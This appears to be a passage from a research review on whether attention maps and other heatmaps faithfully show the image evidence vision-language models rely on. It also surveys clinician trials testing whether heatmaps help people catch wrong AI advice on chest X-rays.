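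*EviViT* (2026) provides a cleaner estimate from an experiment that gave Qwen3-VL-8B a fixed set of crops alongside the full image. Moving the crops to random places lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on 706 questions. The model couldn't replace the crops, so repeated requests for new ones did not contribute to this drop. The experiment shows that the model can use a good crop, but because the model didn't select these crops, it doesn't show how often the model does so when it crops on its own.

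#### One crop at a time

Wang, Peng and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops. They recorded the model's margin, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, just before and just after each crop. They then repeated the step with a random crop and subtracted:

visual evidence gain = change in margin with the real crop − change in margin with a random crop

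For DeepEyes, the margin rose by 0.41 with the real crop and by 0.36 with a random one, so most of the apparent benefit did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and almost zero, so nearly all of the benefit came from the crop's content.

That average combines two groups of crops. For 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops, the margin was already above 0.95, and the crop had almost no effect. For the rest, the crop's content raised the margin by 0.55 on average. The model therefore uses its crops on only some questions, and the transcripts can look alike whether it uses them or not. Nearly all of its accuracy gain from cropping came from about a fifth of the questions.

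Better scores after training don't show that a model uses its crops either. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the effect of the cropping tool from improvements in the model's ability to answer without it, and finds that most of the gain came from those improvements. Training did change the tool's effect, but mainly by making it less harmful.

#### Training models to rely on the crop

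A different training method can make a model's answers depend more on its crops. Zhao, Tan and colleagues reduced the resolution of the full image during training but took the crops from the sharp original. Replacing the trained model's crops then changed its accuracy on V\* by 11.0 points, compared with 3.2 points for a model trained in the usual way.

Liu, Pan and colleagues instead rewarded a model when a second model could answer the question from the crops alone. On V\*, the crops were sufficient in 76% of cases, compared with 41% for Pixel Reasoner. But replacing them with the wrong region lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. A crop can therefore contain everything a reviewer needs to answer the question even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

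### Training on human gaze

If models don't reliably look where they should, developers could train them to look where people look. Gandikota and Bau mention two systems, Voila-A and Gaze-VLM, whose training pushes attention towards human fixations. Because the training rewards a closer match with human gaze, that match isn't evidence that the model has begun to use those regions.

The training could change a model's attention map without changing what the model uses to decide. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that text models can make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. In a VLM, if the reward is based on attention averaged over many heads, training could increase it by changing heads that contribute little to the answer and leaving the heads that matter as they were. Higher accuracy would be stronger evidence that the model uses what it was trained to look at, but the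 extra training itself could also cause the improvement.

To test whether gaze training changes what a model uses to decide, researchers could remove the image regions that people fixated on and compare the effect on the gaze-trained model with the effect on a model trained the same way without the gaze data. If removal harms the gaze-trained model more, it has come to depend more on those regions. If it harms both equally, the gaze training has probably changed little except the heatmap.

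## Tests of heatmaps against verified evidence

Researchers can score a heatmap for faithfulness only if they know what the model used. The image regions people mark show only what it should have used, so a faithful heatmap can differ from them. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, adds that an unfaithful heatmap can match them, for example by highlighting a boat when the classifier relied on the water around it.

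### Early checks on image classifiers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on the model. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

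They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn. Maps from integrated gradients, which add up gradients as the image fades in from black, still showed the shape of the object, and an analyst could have mistaken them for explanations. These checks established that looking convincing is not evidence that a map is faithful to the model. A map that passes them depends on the model but may still highlight the wrong evidence.

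Deleting the highlighted pixels may test a heatmap more directly, but it can also lower accuracy by making the images look unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a set of photographs, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Classifiers trained from scratch on the damaged photographs scored 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from missing information.

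Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that each heatmap method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured how far accuracy fell. The basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking, but two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better. However, the retrained classifier may rely on evidence that the original ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test favours blurry maps.

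### Verifying the evidence first

Xiong and colleagues established that a marked region mattered to a model before using it to score heatmaps. They took 6,170 questions from three collections of chest X-rays. Each question asked whether there was evidence of a particular finding, which was always present, so the correct answer was always Yes. For each of six VLMs, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, answered differently when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region, and answered the same way after each of two edits to the background.

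MedGround-Bench contains 3,940 samples. Each sample pairs a question with a model, so the same X-ray can appear several times. The model answers directly in 1,880 samples and reasons step by step before answering in the other 2,060.

Only about 5% of the original pairs passed the filters. On ImaGenome, one of the three collections, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed all three filters. MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, but 20% passed. A model that tends to answer Yes regardless of the image would produce a pattern like Gemma3-4B's. But a model may still have used the finding in a pair that failed the filters, because requiring the answer to flip is a strict test.

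### How existing maps scored

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing attribution methods, which are procedures that score parts of the input by their supposed importance to an output. They turned each heatmap into boxes by keeping the brightest tenth of its non-zero pixels and drawing a box around each cluster. They then compared the boxes with the marked region:

precision = overlap / area of the map's boxes

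recall = overlap / area of the marked region

IoU = overlap / total area covered by either

IoU stands for intersection over union. The table gives results for direct answers in two of the collections, averaged over the six models.

| Method | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | VinDR-CXR IoU | VinDR-CXR precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
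| Selected attention head | 15.9% | 48.2% | 19.1% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 60.3% | 36.7% | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GradCAM | 34.5% | 44.8% | 80.6% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 39.3% | 99.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 64.7% | 80.1% | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but its recall of nearly 100% suggests that it highlights almost the entire X-ray. It scores well because the marked regions in ImaGenome are large. Precision, the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the marked region, is more informative for smaller maps. It was about 48% for the selected attention head, compared with 39% for a map that highlights nearly everything. This advantage is small, given that Xiong and colleagues chose the head for each model because it located evidence best on a separate set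 of questions. Occlusion, which blacks out small squares one at a time and measures the effect on the answer, reached 60%.

Turning the maps into boxes put some methods at a disadvantage. If a marked region covers 39% of an X-ray and a map keeps only a tenth of the pixels, the map's IoU can't exceed about 26% unless its boxes take in extra area. Xiong and colleagues therefore also tuned the cut-off for each method and model. Averaged over all three collections, IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. But gradient-weighted attention, which marks almost everything, averages about 26% on these samples without tuning, so the tuned maps were no better by this measure.

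### MedFocus

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, averaged 37.9%. It uses no attention weights and instead tests one part of the anatomy at a time:

1. It matches the X-ray to a normal one on which 11 regions, such as the left lung and the heart, are already marked. The matching allows for disease having changed the amount of tissue in a region. A second model then tidies the outlines.
2. It blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes.
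3. It reports the region or pair with the largest effect. If no region lowers the answer's relative probability by more than a quarter, it marks the whole image.

The effect of blacking out a region is

Δ = Σ max(0, log p − log p′)

Here p is the probability of a token in the original answer given the full X-ray, p′ is its probability with the region blacked out, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. If the probability of a one-word answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δ is 1.1. Because of the maximum, Δ counts only decreases in probability.

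MedFocus hides a whole organ at once, which is probably why it beats occlusion on large findings. When occlusion hides one small square of an enlarged heart, the rest stays visible to the model.

MedFocus's lead on ImaGenome is less impressive because it chooses among anatomical regions that ImaGenome defines and uses to locate findings. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions are much smaller, its IoU was only 1.3 points higher than occlusion's, and its precision was lower than occlusion's. When asked about a small nodule, MedFocus tends to mark a whole lung, which tells a doctor little about whether the model used the nodule or something else in the lung.

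Xiong and colleagues also compared blacking out the chosen region with blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the chosen region hidden and 0.57 with the other box hidden. But MedFocus picks whichever region has the largest effect, so the selection guarantees some of this difference.

The filters limit what the benchmark can show. They exclude cases in which the model could fall back on evidence elsewhere, as well as all wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining. In the cases that remain, the model may still have used extra evidence outside the marks, and a map that correctly shows this evidence gets a lower precision score. Findings spread over several regions can pass the filters because the editor removes the finding from all of them at once. Findings that span more than two regions make up 45% of the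 ImaGenome samples that passed, compared with 28% of the original questions.

Despite these limits, the benchmark is good evidence against the attention maps. In each case the marked region demonstrably affected the answer, yet even a specially selected attention head located that region poorly.

### Comparing attention with the effect of each patch

Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit also included unverified cases. They hid each patch of an X-ray in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the attention the patch received. In the standard MedGemma-4B, the rank correlation was −0.098, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. The correlation was between −0.050 and −0.168 in fine-tuned versions of the model, and −0.117 in Qwen3-VL-8B. On a second collection of X-rays, the correlations for three versions of MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06.

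LLaVA-RAD, a VLM for chest X-rays, had a positive correlation of 0.137. But 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so there was almost no image effect for its attention to match.

Hiding one patch at a time can miss the effect of a large finding, which may explain part of the weak correlation. But the measured effects were not just noise, since in the standard MedGemma-4B, 14.8% of the total effect fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% of the attention.

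Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that their tests can detect a good map, because GradCAM maps from two chest X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. However, one of these classifiers scored about the same as a fine-tuned MedGemma. The brightest point was inside the outline in 37.5% of the classifier's maps and 42.9% of MedGemma's attention maps. The outlines held 20.9% of the total weight in the classifier's maps and 21.4% in MedGemma's. This comparison therefore separates the classifiers from the VLMs less clearly than they suggest. The patch-by-patch results are stronger evidence against the attention maps.

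### When the text is enough

Deletion tests are also unreliable for questions that a model can answer without the image. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) give the example of a model asked whether a photograph contains a tennis racket. They deleted parts of the photograph, starting with the racket, and the model's confidence barely changed. They argue that the text left enough information to support the answer, so the test gave a bad score to a map that marked the racket perfectly. In an insertion test, if the text alone already makes the model fully confident, restoring any part of the image gives a perfect score, even if the map is random.

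The racket example is ambiguous because it treats a human-drawn box as the perfect explanation. The bad score is fair if the model ignored the racket, but unfair if the model used the racket and could have answered without it. Deletion alone can't distinguish these cases, just as attention knockout can't detect a route when another can replace it.

Ky and colleagues propose measuring how much the highlighted patches and words contribute together beyond what they contribute separately:

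synergy = f(patches and words) − f(patches) − f(words) + f(neither)

Here f is the probability of the answer when the model receives only the parts in brackets. If f is 0.80 with both patches and words, 0.20 with the patches alone, 0.30 with the words alone and 0.10 with neither, the synergy is 0.40. If the words alone give 0.80 and the patches add nothing, the synergy is 0.

They repeat the calculation while revealing more of the highest-ranked patches and words, make a similar calculation while deleting them, and average the results. On 200 examples, this average had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a more exact measure of interaction and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281.

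They then tested eight attribution methods on three small VLMs and three sets of questions. AttnLRP, which traces an answer's score backwards through the network, scored highest, at 0.102. Attention rollout scored 0.101, and a random ranking scored 0.073. Two methods designed for VLMs, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both scored 0.081. The best methods beat the random ranking reliably but only slightly, and the choice of VLM affected scores more than the choice of method. On one set of questions about objects, a random ranking in an InternVL model scored higher (0.126) than AttnLRP in Qwen2.5-VL (0.077).

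Rollout came close to the top in Ky and colleagues' test but last on Xiong and colleagues' ImaGenome samples. Both results can be right. Ky and colleagues use a map's full ranking of patches and don't check where the patches are, whereas Xiong and colleagues keep only the brightest tenth. A few stray bright patches could make rollout's boxes inaccurate even if the rest of its ranking were reasonable. The two tests also used different models and images.

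However, high synergy isn't the same as faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful explanation would show no synergy if the model relied only on the words. The measure is useful for questions that require both the image and the text, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether a particular answer required both.

### Newer maps

The patch-by-patch tests of attention mostly concern the information the model takes in at one step, but some newer methods trace information through the whole response. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines attention weights with value vectors to estimate how much each token contributes to each later one, then adds up all the direct and indirect paths. In one example, an officer's cap in a photograph was important evidence. Scoring only its direct contribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the single strongest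 path ranked it 51st, and adding up all the paths ranked it second.

On image patches from MMStar, a set of mixed visual questions, the method that traces indirect paths scored 0.352 on deletion, where lower is better. AttnLRP scored 0.384 and rollout 0.439. Tracing these paths therefore seems to help, but a better ranking can still put the wrong patches at the top.

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts an image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the target is present. The value of each cell in the map is the probability of Yes for its row multiplied by the probability of Yes for its column. This takes 16 runs. The researchers also used the method on GPT-6-sol, a closed model, through its public interface.

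They tested the maps by greying out the top eight of the 64 cells and asking the original question again. The table shows how many of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers changed.

| Cells chosen by | Questions about text in photographs | Questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |

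Attention found some of the evidence when the answer was text in the photograph, but did no better than random choice on the other questions. In three other models, AnswerMap and occlusion were within a point of each other on the text questions, so the advantage over attention seems to come from testing the image rather than from using strips. Even AnswerMap's regions left nearly half of the answers about text unchanged. If an image contains two matching objects, AnswerMap also wrongly highlights the empty cells where their rows and columns cross.

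Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, report a more favourable result for attention. They combine attention from all heads and layers while a model answers questions about charts, and conclude from a deletion test that the resulting maps are faithful. Attention may work better on charts because the answer often depends on a particular label or bar, much as it beat random choice on text in photographs. But maps that pass a deletion test on average can still be wrong about a particular answer.

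### Testing a region directly

None of these maps identifies the evidence reliably enough for a reviewer to trust it without a further test. Most of the maps that come closest, including occlusion, AnswerMap and MedFocus, are made by changing the image and rerunning the model. One exception is the visual grounder in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, which did well in a masking test but was built to select regions.

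A reviewer who already suspects that a diagnosis depended on a particular region, such as the heart, can test this without a heatmap or access to the attention weights. The reviewer runs the model twice more, once with the heart covered and once with a different area of the same size covered, and compares the effects on the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used this kind of test on CheXagent-2-3b, a chest X-ray model whose attention to the image they couldn't extract. In one collection of X-rays, the model relied on the area inside the radiologist's box. Covering that area with a grey rectangle reduced the model's margin in favour of its answer by 0.57 more than covering a random area did. Blurring it instead gave a difference of 0.69, so the result didn't depend on the grey rectangle. In another collection, the difference was 0.04 and could have been due to chance, so there was no clear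 sign that the model relied on the boxed area there.

A direct test that covers part of the image still has the weaknesses of any deletion. Using a realistic edit instead of a covered box requires an image editor that works well on that kind of picture.

Maps remain useful when nobody knows which region to test. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, an attention map took 0.4 seconds per sample, MedFocus 1.7 and occlusion 2.6. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) treats the problem as a search for a small set of regions that holds up under testing, while limiting the number of model runs. An attention map could suggest where to start that search, but a reviewer who tests only its bright areas will miss any evidence in the dark ones.

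## Studies of people who review AI decisions with heatmaps

Even an imperfect heatmap would be worth showing if it helped people notice when an AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly with clinicians, by mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how often people follow each. Heatmaps sometimes help people use good advice, but there is little evidence that they help people reject bad advice.

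### Heatmaps from a biased AI

In the best-known trial, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each case was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

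Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models deliberately biased to, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The table combines figures from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and from Healthcare Dive.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
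| No AI | | 73% |
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | 76% |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 points | 77% |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | 62% |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.0 points | 64% |

When the AI was biased, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, even though the heatmaps contained a warning. In one example, the patient didn't have pneumonia and the map highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Someone who expects heatmaps to be imprecise could easily dismiss colour on the collarbones as noise.

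A second randomised experiment compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right six times and wrong twice. One group saw a box around the suspicious region, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, the physicians were 92.8% accurate with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference that could be due to chance.

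Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as trust without checking. The two groups did not clearly differ in how useful they found the advice, so people may not notice this effect on themselves. The experiment had no group without explanations, and because radiologists had drawn the boxes, it measured the effect of pointing at a plausible region rather than of revealing a model's reasoning.

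Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, report a more favourable result for boxes. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was wrong on 12 of them. In four of those 12, the AI labelled an X-ray with lung cancer normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% with the AI's label alone and 20.7% when the AI also drew boxes on the X-rays it labelled abnormal.

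However, the missed cancers had no boxes because the AI had called those X-rays normal, so the radiologists can't have caught these errors by inspecting the AI's evidence. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the rest. The session with boxes also always came last. With five readers and four cases, the improvement was only two or three readings out of 20.

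### Gradient heatmaps and attention maps

Few of these trials tested raw attention. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods in these studies, 45 were gradient methods such as GradCAM and two were attention maps.

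Trials of gradient heatmaps can show how people react to a coloured region on an image, and a reviewer who sees only the finished picture would probably react to an attention map in much the same way. But the trials can't show how often an attention map would contain a useful warning, because GradCAM computes its map for a particular answer, while an attention map may mainly show attention sinks.

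Studies of visual question answering tested attention more directly. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) used both attention maps and GradCAM, and reached the preliminary conclusion that such explanations did not yet help people predict a model's behaviour more accurately. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people judged whether a model could answer a question correctly. They were right 57.18% of the time without an attention map and 56.87% with one, compared with 50% for guessing.

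People in the 2021 study found attention maps helpful when the model attended to the right region and answered correctly, or attended to the wrong region and answered wrongly. The maps misled them when the model attended to the right region but still answered wrongly. Adding a second map, of regions likely to cause errors, made the explanations more helpful in these cases. Newer models also often attend to the right region and answer wrongly, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did when it miscounted in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). Mann and colleagues found that a probe of the model's hidden states may also detect errors better than attention does.

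### What newer trials changed

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, distinguished whether the advice was correct from whether its explanation was correct. Each of 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 chest X-rays with suggestions from a small VLM, and 70% of the suggestions were right. Each suggestion came alone, with a GradCAM heatmap, with a written explanation or with both. Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is different from how faithful it was to the model.

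Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four formats. But heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when their quality didn't match that of the advice, such as when a medically sensible map accompanied a wrong diagnosis. Poor heatmaps also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

Written explanations caused more over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heatmaps. They still preferred text and ranked heatmaps last. They also thought the heatmap system was less accurate, although the same model had produced all the suggestions. When the explanation was as good or as bad as the advice, people did best with text and a heatmap together.

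Later studies don't give heatmaps much more support. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about heatmaps, boxes, written reports and chatbots. Participants rated heatmaps as harder to understand than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5) and made the most false diagnoses with them. But each person saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per format, so the choice of X-rays may explain the difference in false diagnoses.

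Ud Din and colleagues' review shows why heatmaps can seem more useful than they are. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, but only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong AI advice. Two of the six found a benefit, both with designs meant to counter over-reliance, while two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In another study, AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant increase. In the only real-time deployment among the more reliable studies, 45 emergency physicians didn't change their diagnoses after seeing an accurate AI's predictions with GradCAM heatmaps.

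Trials of written evidence show that an average score can hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's overall score but did not make them better at recognising errors. Agreement with correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a sharper trade-off among 46 physicians. When the AI's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who were initially wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But those who were initially right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

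A more promising approach is to give people something to check. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the eyes of 56 clinically trained people as they looked for fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Half could open a card that had no heatmap but named a region and the signs to look for there. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card moved their eyes between the AI's advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others. People with access to the card also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3.

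They rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2%, but Han and colleagues don't treat this small difference as evidence of better diagnosis. People can look back at an image and still not recognise what is there, as happened with the radiologists who looked directly at nodules and missed them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which tested fact-checking rather than images, people benefited most reliably from seeing the evidence an AI had found without its verdict.

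### How a plausible map creates misplaced trust

Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia and its heatmap highlights the lower right lung. The doctor looks there, sees a hazy patch, knows that pneumonia can look like this, and concludes that the AI noticed the same haze and reasoned the same way. But the doctor got only the location from the map, and would have found and interpreted the haze in the same way if the highlight had come from a different model or, as in the experiment with boxes, from a radiologist.

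The doctor may therefore mistake their own judgment for a second opinion from the AI. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, for example, describes a model as "behaving credibly" if its GradCAM map highlights the anatomy that an experienced clinician would examine. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing the heatmap in 86.7% of evaluations, but the paper cautions that agreement with experts doesn't show that a map is faithful.

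A heatmap on the right region is good evidence that an answer is correct only if wrong answers come with such maps much less often than correct ones do. For example, suppose a model is correct 80% of the time, and its map falls on the right region for 90% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A map on the right region then raises the probability that the answer is correct from 80% to only 81%, while a map on the wrong region lowers it to 73%.

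Heatmaps can still show reviewers where to look. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors who used an AI for chest X-rays valued its heatmap for locating single abnormalities. A doctor using a heatmap this way only needs to check whether something abnormal is at the highlighted spot, regardless of what the model used to decide.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps have exposed

A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant region can be more informative, because the reviewer has no medical reason to find it convincing. It may reveal a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on side markers, annotations and image borders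 instead of signs of disease in the lungs. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis* describes a similar case, in which GradCAM showed that a model focused on the edge of the image.

Jabbour and colleagues knew that the model in their trial used signs of age as a shortcut, because they had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heatmap correctly pointed to the bones. Clinicians judging one patient at a time often didn't benefit from it, but a developer who compared many such maps could well have spotted the pattern.

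Heatmaps can also lead reviewers to suspect that a model reached a correct answer for the wrong reason, which accuracy figures can't do. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified chest X-rays, and in nine they saw signs that the model was focusing on artefacts. Researchers still need to test such suspicions, for example by pasting a marker onto other X-rays to see whether the answers change.

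A heatmap that looks sensible doesn't rule out that the model used a shortcut. A model could recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it. The drain is in the chest, so a heatmap that highlighted it might look as if it marked the disease.

### Access to attention weights

Many reviewers can't inspect attention because companies that offer closed models through an app or programming interface usually don't provide the attention weights. A company could supply a heatmap with each answer, but its customers couldn't check how the company made it.

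The attention weights of an open model can also be hard to obtain, because fast attention software computes them in small blocks and doesn't store them. For a prompt of 3,300 tokens, each of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads has about 11 million weights. Storing all 12.5 billion or so would take about 25 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each.

An analyst who needs the attention from only one answer token can compute about 4 million weights, which is manageable but still requires access to the model's internals. Even with full access, an attention map is weaker evidence if developers trained the model to produce it, because training can make the model's attention differ from what drives its output.
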